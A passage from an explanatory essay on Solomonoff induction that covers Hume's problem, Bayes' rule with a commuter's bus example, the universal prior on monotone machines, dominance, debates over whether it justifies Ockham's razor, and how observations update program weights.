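# Solomonoff induction: how it learns from observed data, and what that means for arguments from the projected future

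## What problem is Solomonoff induction meant to solve?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for a problem much older than computers, predicting the next item in a sequence of observations from the earlier ones. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American mathematician trained in physics, proposed it in 1960 and developed it in more detail in 1964. The method averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly. People study it mainly as a standard that describes how a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn from experience, and how much that reasoner would have to assume before observing anything.

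### Hume's problem

Bread of a certain look has always been nourishing, so people expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* uses this example to introduce inductive inference, the step from what we have observed to what we have not. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what this step rests on. "The contrary of every matter of fact is still possible," he wrote in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (reproduced by Hume Texts Online), and we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. In this sense, past data are logically compatible with any continuation. Hume then argued that no reasoning could close the gap. According to *The Problem of Induction*, his argument was that a demonstrative argument (one from logic alone) yields the wrong kind of conclusion, and a probable argument (one from experience) is circular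 because it assumes that the unobserved will resemble the observed. Hume did not deny that we draw inductive inferences or suggest that we stop.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with a man called Fred, who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4. But the builders may have used the prime numbers (counting 1 as a prime), in which case the next is 5. The numbers Fred has seen fit both rules equally well.

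The example also suggests a way to state the problem mathematically. We write everything observed so far as a finite sequence of bits, x_1 … x_t, called the observation string. The task is to assign a probability to each of the two possible next bits. When the next bit arrives, we append it to the string and repeat. Weather records and share prices are already sequences. Classification becomes a sequence if we write each object followed by its class, then a new object, and ask what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any inductive problem can be put in this form, and they add that a "future observation" can concern the distant past. If someone digs up a fossil tomorrow, the find goes at the end of the string, however long ago the animal died, because the string records the order in which things reach the observer, which may differ from the order in which they happened.

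It is hopeless to look for a continuation that must follow from the data, but we can look for a reasonable way to assign probabilities to the continuations that might follow. This more modest goal does not resolve Hume's problem of induction.

### Bayes' rule, with a bus

The standard tool for the modest version goes back to Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman who died in 1761. A friend published his essay on the subject two years later. The tool works with hypotheses, which here means anything that specifies what observations to expect, either outright or as probabilities.

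Suppose a commuter new to a neighbourhood considers two hypotheses about the morning bus. Either the line is reliable and the bus has a 90% chance of being on time each day, or it is erratic and the chance is 50%. The commuter has no idea which is true and gives each hypothesis a weight of 0.5. These starting weights are the *prior*. The bus is on time on the first three mornings. With 1 for "on time" and 0 for "late", the observation string is 111.

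The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the observed data. This is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for the reliable line and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the erratic line. To apply Bayes' rule, the commuter multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each rescaled result is the hypothesis's *posterior*, or posterior weight.

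| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 111 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable line | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.3645 | 0.85 |
| Erratic line | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.15 |

In symbols, for a hypothesis H and an observation string x:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / Σ_i P(x | H_i) · P(H_i)

The denominator sums over all the hypotheses under consideration, which rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. To predict the fourth morning, the commuter averages the two hypotheses' forecasts by their posterior weights. The probability that the bus is on time is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84. If the bus is late, the weight on "reliable" is multiplied by 0.1 and the weight on "erratic" by 0.5. After rescaling, the weight on "reliable" falls from 0.85 to about 0.54.

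The arithmetic is uncontroversial, since the rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The priors in the second column of the table are harder to justify. If the commuter had heard bad things about the local buses and started with 0.1 on "reliable", the same three mornings would have raised that probability to only 0.39, and the forecast for the fourth would have been 0.66. Bayes' rule allows either starting point. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the establishment view among Bayesians that rationality requires your degrees of belief to cohere and requires you to update them on the evidence, but doesn't constrain where you start. On this view, the prior carries your inductive assumptions, and nothing justifies those in any absolute sense.

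Enough data often make the starting probabilities irrelevant. After ten punctual mornings in a row, the two commuters assign probabilities of 0.997 and 0.975, and the difference hardly matters. But data change the odds between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses give those data different probabilities. Fred's two rules both gave probability 1 to the numbers 1, 2, 3, so after three houses the odds between them are the same as when he started. And a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there, because updating multiplies that zero by the likelihood.

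### Why an even-handed prior does not help

The obvious remedy is to be neutral and treat all the hypotheses alike. Pierre-Simon Laplace tried this for events that either happen or fail on each trial, with a fixed but unknown chance of happening. He spread the prior evenly over every possible value of that chance, from 0 to 1. After s successes in n trials, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for success on the next. Laplace applied the formula to Hume's own example. Taking the Earth to be 5,000 years old, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and so put the probability of another one at 1,826,214/1,826,215. (He said at once that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than that. Critics tended to skip this part.)

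Laplace's prior gives a sensible probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, but although it looks neutral, it rules out every strict law in advance. It spreads probability over a continuum of possible values for the chance of a sunrise, so any single value, including 1, has probability zero. The hypothesis that the chance is exactly 1 therefore starts at probability zero and stays there after any number of sunrises. Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point with ravens. After seeing a million black ravens and no others, a reasoner with this prior is still certain that not all ravens are black.

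You can fix this by hand. If you put half of the prior weight on the value 1 and spread the rest evenly, observing a hundred black ravens raises the probability that all ravens are black to about 99%. But favouring 1 needs a justification, because other values are reasonable hypotheses too, such as exactly one half or, as Rathmanner and Hutter suggest, 1/π. Someone has to choose which hypotheses get weight and how much, and it would be better not to make that choice anew for each problem. Solomonoff's idea was to take the list of hypotheses from the theory of computation.

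### Programs and universal machines

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device to make precise what it means to follow a fixed procedure. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time and moves to a neighbouring cell, and a finite table of rules that determines each step from the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Although the device is very simple, every other serious attempt to define "fixed procedure" has produced the same class of tasks that a Turing machine can perform. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this class includes everything a person could compute by following rules.

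Some Turing machines are universal. A universal machine takes as input a description of any other machine, together with that machine's input, and does what that machine would have done. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory, and a program is the description it is given.

Any computable regularity has a program, because a computable pattern is one that some step-by-step procedure generates, and a universal machine can run any such procedure once it is written in the machine's code. A program of about one line can generate the house numbers on Fred's street, whether the rule is "add one" or "next prime". A short loop can print a thousand 9s. A thousand digits drawn at random also have a program, but it is very likely barely shorter than the digits themselves, because it has to contain them.

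Solomonoff induction can also handle chance, because a program can output probabilities for bits it cannot predict exactly. The hypothesis that the bus line is reliable is a program that outputs a probability of 0.9 every morning. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The program for it computes the digits of π for the even-numbered bits and outputs a probability of one half for each odd-numbered bit.

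Programs avoid the problem with Laplace's even spread. Each program is a finite string of bits, so all of them can be put in one endless list and given positive weights that add up to no more than 1, such as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The weights can't be equal, because infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to infinity. "The sun rises every day" is on the list, so it starts with a positive weight and can gain more from experience. Programs also have a length, which gives a measure of simplicity that applies to any subject. Rathmanner and Hutter see this approach as combining two old maxims. Epicurus held that we should keep every theory that agrees with the data, and Ockham's razor tells us to prefer the simplest. If a watch shows one o'clock, it may be one o'clock, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. A reasoner who keeps both explanations but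 gives less weight to the second, more complicated one follows both maxims.

The list covers only computable regularities. Sterkenburg points out that this is still an inductive assumption, and he quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as anyone knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. The assumption is much weaker than those scientists make every day, but no string of observations could establish it, so Hume's objection still applies.

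### From Solomonoff's reports to Levin's mathematics

Solomonoff studied physics in Chicago in the late 1940s, where he got to know the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to base probability on logic alone. Gács and Vitányi describe an exchange between Solomonoff and John McCarthy in the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name and which McCarthy helped organise. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem came down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered a counterexample, the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning. McCarthy replied that if you saw a machine produce the beginning and then carry on, you would surely accept what followed as a reasonable extrapolation. The question stayed open because countless machines produce the same beginning and then continue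 differently, and nobody at Dartmouth had a rule for weighing them against one another.

Solomonoff's 1960 report contained such a rule. It gives a sequence a prior probability of 2^(−n), where n is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces the sequence on a general-purpose computer. Gács and Vitányi explain that this first version had flaws. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so weights of 2^(−n) add up to 1 for each length and to infinity over all lengths, and Solomonoff had to add an extra shrinking factor to correct this. Because the rule uses only the shortest program, it also assigns only powers of two, and it ignores every other program that would have produced the same data.

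Solomonoff's two-part 1964 paper offered four models of induction. One is a Bayesian model whose prior comes from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print the sequence. Solomonoff acknowledged in his summary of the first part, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, that "few rigorous results are presented." In a reassuring check in the second part, the new method reproduced Laplace's rule of succession for a sequence of independent trials with a fixed chance of success.

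Andrei Kolmogorov, working in Moscow on questions about randomness, independently arrived at the same measure of complexity in 1963–64. Around 1970, his student Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's prior rigorous by using machines that read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output as they go. On such machines, the sum over programs converges without further adjustment and includes every program that yields the data. Levin also proved that, up to a constant factor, the resulting prior gives every string at least as much probability as any computable prior does. The later theorems depend on this property. Because some programs stop producing output partway, the new prior is only a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of a string's continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. The shortfall bothered Solomonoff, who argued with Levin for a long time in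 favour of rescaling the probabilities.

Researchers disagree about whether Solomonoff induction solves Hume's problem. Rathmanner and Hutter believe it essentially does. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi more cautiously describes a partial answer to the question of where a valid prior comes from. One universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give nearly the same predictions, but nobody can compute it. Sterkenburg thinks the search for a universal predictor fails for reasons related to this incomputability. Caution seems right, since the method requires the world to be computable and the reasoner using it to be incomputable.

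This disagreement is only about the prior, though. Once the prior is set, only observed bits change the weights. The commuter's probability of 0.84 for the fourth morning was calculated from the weights and was not itself an observation, so the weights stayed the same until the bus came or failed to come. Yet some well-known arguments draw conclusions about our present situation from things that have not happened. The doomsday argument relies on people who may yet be born, and the simulation argument relies on simulated minds that later civilisations may create. If only observed data change the weights, can premises about the future support these conclusions?

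## How is the universal prior defined?

Suppose we choose a computer's program by tossing a fair coin each time the machine reads another bit of input, supplying a 1 for heads or a 0 for tails. Most programs chosen this way do nothing of interest, but some print orderly output. The universal prior, M, gives each observation string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Levin made this prior rigorous. An exact definition also has to specify what kind of machine it uses and how to add up the probabilities.

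### Monotone machines

The machine must be *monotone*, meaning that it never revises a symbol it has printed, so more input can lengthen the output but can't change what is already there. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, describe a computer with a one-way input tape that it reads once, a one-way output tape that it can only write on, and a work tape for its calculations. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, compares this to a universe generated one frame at a time by a program that never alters earlier frames. An observation string grows in the same way, because each new observation is added to the end.

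A monotone machine doesn't have to stop, so a short program can print forever. Someone who has observed only x can't tell how much more will follow. We therefore count any finite input that makes the machine print x, whatever it prints afterwards. Each toss halves the probability, so the chance of tossing a particular input p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

We can't simply add up these chances. If the input 0 already makes the machine print x, then so do 00, 01, 000 and every other input that starts with 0, and adding them all would count the same coin tosses over and over. The sum includes only *minimal* programs, meaning inputs that produce x but would fail to if we removed even the last bit. One minimal program for x can't be the beginning of another, since the longer one would then contain bits it didn't need. Any run of coin tosses therefore starts with at most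 one of them. The events exclude one another, so we can add their probabilities, and the total can't exceed 1. In symbols:

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)), where p runs over the minimal programs for x

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) points out that a "minimal" program need not be the shortest. A long, clumsy program also counts as minimal if the machine needs its last bit.

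### A machine with four instructions

A toy machine small enough to work through by hand shows how the sum behaves. It reads up to three bits to find its instruction, then carries it out.

| Input begins with | What the machine prints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1111… forever |
| 10 | 1010… forever |
| 110 | 11, then nothing more |
| 111 | a copy of the rest of the input |

If 1 again stands for a punctual bus and the bus has been on time twice, then x = 11. This string has three minimal programs. The input 0 has a chance of 1/2, and the input 110 has a chance of 1/8. The input 11111, which is the copying instruction followed by the string itself, has a chance of 1/32. The input 10 no longer counts because the second bit it prints is a 0. The three chances add up to 21/32, or about 0.66.

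Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same weights by counting. They treat all inputs of a given length as equally likely and ask what fraction of them produce x. The toy machine has 32 possible five-bit inputs. Those that produce x are the sixteen that begin with 0, the four that begin with 110, and 11111, so the fraction is again 21/32. The one-bit program gets the most weight because the four bits after it can be filled in sixteen ways, none of which changes the output.

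To predict the next bit b, we divide:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

This is ordinary conditional probability, since every output that begins with xb also begins with x. On the toy machine, the minimal programs for 111 are 0 and 111111, so 111 gets 1/2 + 1/64 = 33/64. The only minimal program for 110 is 111110, so 110 gets 1/64. Dividing both by 21/32 gives a probability of 33/42, or about 0.79, for a third punctual morning and 1/42, or about 0.02, for a late bus.

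### Where the rest of the probability goes

The two predictions add up to only 0.81. The other 0.19 belongs to the instruction 110, which prints 11 and then falls silent. It fits everything the commuter has observed, but it gives no probability to either value of the next bit. This is why M is only a semimeasure. In general,

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x)

and the shortfall is the chance that the machine prints x and nothing more.

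It's less clear what the shortfall means. Lang likens it to the possibility of the universe ending at any moment. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that binary prediction is fully general, because if bits can encode any possibility, they can presumably encode the end of the universe too. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, with good reason. A program can list all the monotone machines, because each has a finite table of rules, but no program can list all those that keep printing without including some that stop. A list that includes every computable hypothesis must therefore also include machines that stop printing.

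### One machine that imitates all the others

The toy machine can do only four things, but defining M requires a universal monotone machine, U. Its input starts with a code that identifies the machine to imitate, followed by that machine's own input. If I(i) is the code for the i-th machine, T_i, and p is the rest of the input, then U(I(i)p) = T_i(p).

The universal machine has to detect where the code stops, and the tape has no spaces or commas. A *self-delimiting* code solves this by including its own length. Lang describes roughly the following scheme. Suppose the description of a machine is 10110, which has five bits. Five in binary is 101, which has three digits. We write three 1s and a 0, then 101, then the description, giving 111010110110. The universal machine counts the 1s up to the first 0 and gets three, reads three more bits to get the number five, then reads five more bits to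 complete the description. Since every code includes its length in this way, no code can be the beginning of another.

The first definition of M(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the minimal programs p for x on a universal monotone machine. Its values depend on which universal machine we choose, and nobody can compute them exactly.

### The same prior as a weighted average

The second definition looks more like the commuter's table of hypotheses. It starts with a list ν_1, ν_2, ν_3, … of all *lower semicomputable semimeasures*, gives each a positive weight w_i, and averages what they predict:

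ξ(x) = Σ_i w_i · ν_i(x), with every w_i > 0 and Σ_i w_i ≤ 1

Each ν_i is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to observation strings. It is a semimeasure because it may lose some probability as the string grows, as the toy machine did. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate its values from below. M has this property because we can run the machine on every possible input in parallel and, whenever one prints x, add that input's weight to a running total. The total never decreases, and it gets as close to M(x) as we like, although we never learn how close it is. The weights w_i must be lower semicomputable too. The weighted average is called a *universal mixture* because it includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

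Researchers had long known that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved that they define exactly the same class of priors, so the probabilities given by any universal machine can also be obtained from some list of weights, and vice versa. The empty string is an exception, because M gives it probability 1 and a mixture always gives it slightly less.

The first half of their proof only regroups the sum. Every program that prints anything on a universal machine consists of a code I(i) followed by an input p for machine T_i. Grouping the programs by code and taking out the common factor 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) leaves, for each group, the probability that T_i, fed with coin tosses, prints an output beginning with x. Levin had shown that these probabilities, taken over all monotone machines, give every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Because no code is the beginning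 of another, the factors add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). On the toy machine, the four instructions have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and they assign the string 11 the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 1/4. The weighted average is 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 + 1/32, which is 21/32 as before.

For the other half, Wood and colleagues start with the weights and build a machine to match. They write each weight as a sum of powers of two and give the hypothesis one code for each power. For example, a hypothesis with weight 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8 gets a two-bit code and a three-bit code.

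The theorem also explains how M, a sum over deterministic programs, can handle random data. The input continues after the code, and the machine can use those later bits as a source of randomness. The toy machine's copying instruction amounts to the hypothesis that the observations are fair coin tosses, because it copies the coin tosses on the input tape straight to the output. To imitate the reliable bus line, a machine can treat its next few input bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It reads just enough of them to tell whether the number is below 0.9, prints a 1 if it is and a 0 otherwise, and starts again for the next morning.

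In a more everyday example from Rathmanner and Hutter, you know that one of two doors has a cat behind it and the other a dog, and you are 60% confident that the cat is behind the first. Each of your two hypotheses is completely definite, but weighting them by your confidence gives a probability of 0.6 that the cat is behind the first door. A mixture of enough definite hypotheses can give any probabilities that a program can approximate from below.

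### Prefix complexity

The weights of a universal mixture are ours to choose, within the limits above. Rathmanner and Hutter choose 2^(−K(ν)), where K is *prefix complexity*. The prefix complexity of a finite string is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints exactly that string and halts:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : V(p) = x }

V is a universal machine of a second type, on which no program that halts is the beginning of another program that halts. This condition is stricter than the one on M's minimal programs. As Chedid explains, no minimal program for a string x is the beginning of another minimal program for x, but it can be the beginning of a minimal program for a different string. On the toy machine, for example, 1111 is a minimal program for the string 1, and it is the beginning of 11111, a minimal program for 11.

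A regular string, like the thousand 9s, has low complexity, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

For a hypothesis ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν, or that approximates it from below if it isn't computable. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30. The weights add up to at most 1, again by Kraft's inequality.

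Wood and colleagues also use K to show that M loses some probability at every length. Any program that prints a long output can be made to stop after n bits by putting an instruction in front of it. The instruction takes a fixed number of bits, plus K(n) bits to specify n. The share of an n-bit string's probability that goes to programs that print nothing more is therefore at least c · 2^(−K(n)), for some constant c above zero. This share can be larger at a round number like a million than at a typical number of the same size, because a round number takes fewer bits to specify.

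### Dominance

Most of what M can do as a predictor comes from the property that Levin proved, known as *dominance*. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν there is a constant c > 0 such that

M(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every string x

The proof follows directly from writing M as a mixture. M(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms w_i · ν_i(x), so it is at least as large as any one of them, and the constant c can be the weight of ν in the mixture. If the universal machine has a 100-bit code for ν, then M gives every string at least 2^(−100) times the probability that ν gives it. This factor is tiny, but it is the same however long the string is.

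Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, illustrates how a machine can fall short of this by comparing one that copies its input to its output with one that prints only zeros. The copying machine can produce any string, so it rules nothing out. But it gives a run of n zeros probability 2^(−n), while the other machine gives it probability 1. The ratio shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no positive constant c can stay below it. The toy machine has the same defect, because it can produce a run of zeros only by copying. To dominate a hypothesis, a prior has to give it a definite share of the weight from the start, not just allow the same strings.

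Every universal mixture is dominant, but not every dominant prior is a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues show this by altering a dominant prior so that it gives each value of the first bit a probability of exactly one half. The new prior is still dominant, but it can't be a universal mixture, because its probabilities for the first bit sum to one and those of any universal mixture sum to less. They add that dominance alone is enough to prove that the predictions converge.

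### Does the definition support Ockham's razor?

When a universal machine is fed by a fair coin, short programs get more weight than long ones, which looks to many people like Ockham's razor in mathematical form. Rathmanner and Hutter see in M "a fundamental justification" for the razor. They find it striking that the derivation starts from indifference, with all inputs of the same length equally likely, and ends with a preference for strings that have short descriptions. Sterkenburg's *Occam's data-compressor* sets out the argument this suggests, that predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable because Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case.

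Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, concluded that this argument cannot justify the razor, and he returned to the point in 2026. One of his reasons is that the coin need not be fair, which he proved in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015). We could use a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, or any other computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and still get the same class of priors. (His 2026 chapter combines this with the result of Wood and colleagues in one "representation theorem".) With the 90% coin, the toy machine's one-bit program 0 has a probability of 0.1, while the five-bit program 11111 has a probability of 0.59. Yet for any universal machine fed by a fair coin, another universal machine produces the same M from the biased coin. The rule that each extra bit halves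 a program's weight therefore comes from one way of writing M down, as does the indifference between inputs of equal length.

Defenders can fairly reply that M's values stay the same however we generate it, and that they still favour compressible strings. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the inequality M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where p is the shortest program for x on the machine that defines M. A string with a short program therefore gets a high probability, even if we change the coin. But "short" means short on the chosen machine, and for any given string, we can find two universal machines whose shortest programs for it differ in length by as much as we like.

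Sterkenburg's more serious objection is that the argument does not depend on the preference for simplicity. The predictors are reliable because they are dominant, and a universal mixture is dominant whatever positive weights it uses. We could give a longer hypothesis more weight than a shorter one and the proof would still hold. The proof does need what he calls the assumption of effectiveness, which is that the data come from a source, simple or not, that some procedure can compute or at least approximate.

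The mathematics doesn't fix the weights on individual hypotheses either. In a comment under his introduction, Lang imagines only three machines, the first of which uses its first input bit to choose which of the other two to imitate. Giving each machine a weight of 1/3 produces the same mixture, and so the same predictions, as giving the first machine 0 and the other two 1/2 each. Sterkenburg uses a related result against Hutter's claim that 2^(−K) is the best possible choice of weights because no other choice can exceed it by more than a constant factor. We can rewrite every universal mixture so that its weights have this property, so the property gives 2^(−K) no advantage.

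Lang defends the link between the prior and simplicity differently, assuming only that some program computes our world and that we know nothing about which one, so each bit of the program is as likely to be 0 as 1. Worlds with short descriptions are then more probable. The inference is valid, but the premise already assumes that the bits are set as if by fair coin flips and that a particular machine runs the program. Lang regards M more as a useful model than as a literal account of where the world came from, and admits that the dependence on a machine feels unnatural.

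Any prior over an endless list of programs must have a weak preference for simplicity. At most a thousand programs can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so the weights must eventually become small. But the prior can still favor longer programs over shorter ones within any finite range, even one that includes every program anyone will ever write.

Sterkenburg seems to be right about what makes the predictor reliable. Using M with a fair coin and an ordinary programming language expresses a preference for simple hypotheses. That preference may well be sensible, but the theorems don't prove it correct. The choice of weights matters most for hypotheses that fit the past equally well, like Fred's two house-numbering rules, because only the weights can make one more probable than the other.

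## How does a new observation change the model of the world?

Once we have chosen a universal machine, each observed bit rules out the programs that printed the other bit. We then scale up the weights of the remaining programs by the same factor so that they add up to 1 again. The programs themselves never change. A commuter who learned about buses this way would never repair a faulty theory, but would give more weight to a better one that was on the list from the start.

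### Dropping the programs that were wrong

To make the arithmetic easy, we remove the instruction that stops the toy machine's output. Whenever the input begins with 11, the machine now copies out the bits that follow. This leaves three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Input begins with | What the machine prints | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "all ones" | 0 | 1111… | 1/2 |
| B, "alternating" | 10 | 1010… | 1/4 |
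| C, "fair coin" | 11 | a copy of the rest of the input | 1/4 |

To follow two mornings, we need only the first four bits of input, which have sixteen equally likely values. Eight begin with 0 and belong to A, four begin with 10 and belong to B, and four begin with 11 and belong to C. The inputs for C are 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, which print 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Suppose the bus is on time on the first morning, so the observation string is 1. A and B both print a 1 first, so all their inputs remain. Two of C's inputs, 1100 and 1101, are ruled out because they printed a 0. Fourteen inputs remain, eight for A, four for B and two for C, so the posterior weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Nine of the fourteen print a 1 next (all eight of A's and one of C's), so the probability that the bus is on time again the second morning is 9/14, or about 0.64.

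If the second bus is on time too, those nine inputs remain, and the weights become 8/9 for A, 0 for B and 1/9 for C. If it is late, the other five remain, and the weights become 0 for A, 4/5 for B and 1/5 for C.

The relative weights of the survivors stay the same. A had twice the weight of B before the first morning and still does afterwards, because both printed a 1. B and C began with equal weight, but after the string 10, B has four times the weight of C, because C lost half of its remaining inputs each morning and B lost none.

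### The same update with probabilities

We can get the same numbers without looking at individual inputs, by applying Bayes' rule to one bit at a time:

new weight = old weight × probability given to the observed bit ÷ total

On the first morning, the products are 1/2 × 1 for A, 1/4 × 1 for B and 1/4 × 1/2 for C. They add up to 7/8, and dividing each product by 7/8 gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 again.

| | Prior | After 1 | After 11 | After 10 |
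|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "all ones" | 1/2 | 4/7 | 8/9 | 0 |
| B, "alternating" | 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 | 4/5 |
| C, "fair coin" | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 7/8 | 9/14 | 17/18 | 9/10 |

Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, writes the rule with weights that depend on time. In the notation of the universal mixture, where w_i is the weight of the hypothesis ν_i and ξ is the weighted average:

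w_i(x_1…x_t) = w_i(x_1…x_{t−1}) · ν_i(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) / ξ(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1})

The denominator is the probability that the mixture gave to the bit that arrived. A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it gave that bit a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one. When the second bus is late, the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis rises from 1/7 to 1/5, because it gave a late bus a probability of 1/2 and the mixture gave it 5/14.

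A hypothesis that gave the observed bit probability zero has weight zero from then on. Sterkenburg borrows a phrase for this from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who wrote that such a predictor would "go into a coma", since its next forecast would require dividing by zero. The mixture can still make predictions as long as some other hypothesis gave the observed bit a positive probability. If A and B had been the only hypotheses, a late bus on the first morning would have reduced both weights to zero, leaving nothing to rescale. This can't happen with the full list of computable hypotheses because, as Li and Teng (2026) point out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, it includes the fair coin, which gives every finite string a positive probability.

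The update also removes programs that have stopped printing. On the original toy machine, the instruction that prints 11 and then stops has 4/21 of the weight after two punctual mornings. It is removed when a third bit arrives, whether that bit is 0 or 1, because it didn't print one. The missing probability in a semimeasure therefore belongs to the forecast, and the weights of the surviving hypotheses add up to 1 after each observation.

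### One bit at a time, or all at once

The commuter would get the same weights by updating every morning or by updating once at the end on the whole record. For the string 11, a single update multiplies each prior by the probability of the whole string under that hypothesis, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 1/4 for C. The products are 1/2, 0 and 1/16, which add up to 9/16. Dividing each product by this total gives 8/9, 0 and 1/9, as before.

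Hutter proves the general case with the chain rule, according to which the probability of a string is the probability of its first bit, times the probability of its second bit given the first, and so on. Updating t times multiplies the prior weight w_i by t fractions:

w_i · [ν_i(x_1) / ξ(x_1)] · [ν_i(x_2 | x_1) / ξ(x_2 | x_1)] · … = w_i · ν_i(x_1…x_t) / ξ(x_1…x_t)

The product of the numerators is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the whole string, and the product of the denominators is the probability that the mixture assigned to it. In the example, the mixture's two forecasts were 7/8 and 9/14, and their product is 9/16, the same as the total from the single update.

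So the weights depend only on the prior and the observation string, not on how often we stop to update them. A newcomer who reads two years of the commuter's notes in one evening ends up with the commuter's weights, if they started from the same prior. The order of the bits can still matter, since "alternating" allows 10 and forbids 01.

It also follows that each observation counts only once. Suppose that after two punctual mornings the commuter reread the notes and multiplied by the same likelihoods again. The weight on "all ones" would rise from 8/9 to 32/33, even though no new bus had come. A forecast doesn't change the weights either, because the changes that tomorrow's bus might cause average to zero when weighted by their predicted probabilities.

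### What is the "model of the world"?

In Solomonoff induction, the model of the world is a set of programs, each with a weight. This differs from the ordinary sense of the phrase, a single picture that we correct as we go along. A forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. After the bits 11, for example, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 17/18, which lies between the 1 given by "all ones" and the 1/2 given by "fair coin".

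Rathmanner and Hutter treat "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" as synonyms. They say it isn't necessary to imagine a meaningful mechanism behind the observations, though we tend to do so. A predictor can also forecast well without identifying the true hypothesis.

A predictor can update on a new observation without explicitly computing the posterior weights. The ratio M(xb)/M(x) gives the right forecast, so anything that produces those ratios has in effect done the update. Li and Teng describe a machine learning example in which engineers train a neural network on sequences from many sources, with a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the symbol that actually comes next. If the network is flexible enough and training reaches the minimum penalty, its forecasts match those of the Bayesian mixture over the sources. The network's parameters stay fixed while it reads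 a new sequence, and it doesn't have to store a labelled list of posterior weights.

Many statements we want to assess, such as "All ravens are black", are true in many possible environments that differ in every other way. Rathmanner and Hutter call such a statement a *partial hypothesis*. Its probability is the combined weight of the hypotheses in which it holds. In the bus example, "the bus follows a strict rule" covers A and B, so its probability starts at 3/4 and rises to 6/7 after the first morning. If the second bus is late, the statement's probability falls to 4/5. B has predicted both mornings correctly, but A, which held two thirds of that weight, ruled out a late bus. We can't calculate the likelihood of a partial hypothesis until we specify how its weight is divided among the hypotheses it covers.

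In the bus example, we can tell which hypotheses are strict rules by looking at their outputs. It is harder to tell which hypotheses make "there are other people" true, because we would have to look inside each program and decide whether anything in it amounts to a person. The update only compares each program's output with the observation string, without examining the rest of the computation.

Two programs could both forecast 0.9 for the reliable line each morning, one by storing that number and the other by simulating drivers, roadworks and traffic lights in great detail. Whatever the bus does, the update multiplies both programs' weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as the prior set it. The same can happen with programs that model the whole universe. One might simulate our physics directly. Another might run the Game of Life, a grid of cells with a few simple rules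 that can imitate any computer, until a pattern on the grid simulates the same physics and yields the same observations. If the second program were shorter on the chosen machine, it would always have more weight, and someone who read the posterior as a description of reality would conclude that our world probably runs on a grid.

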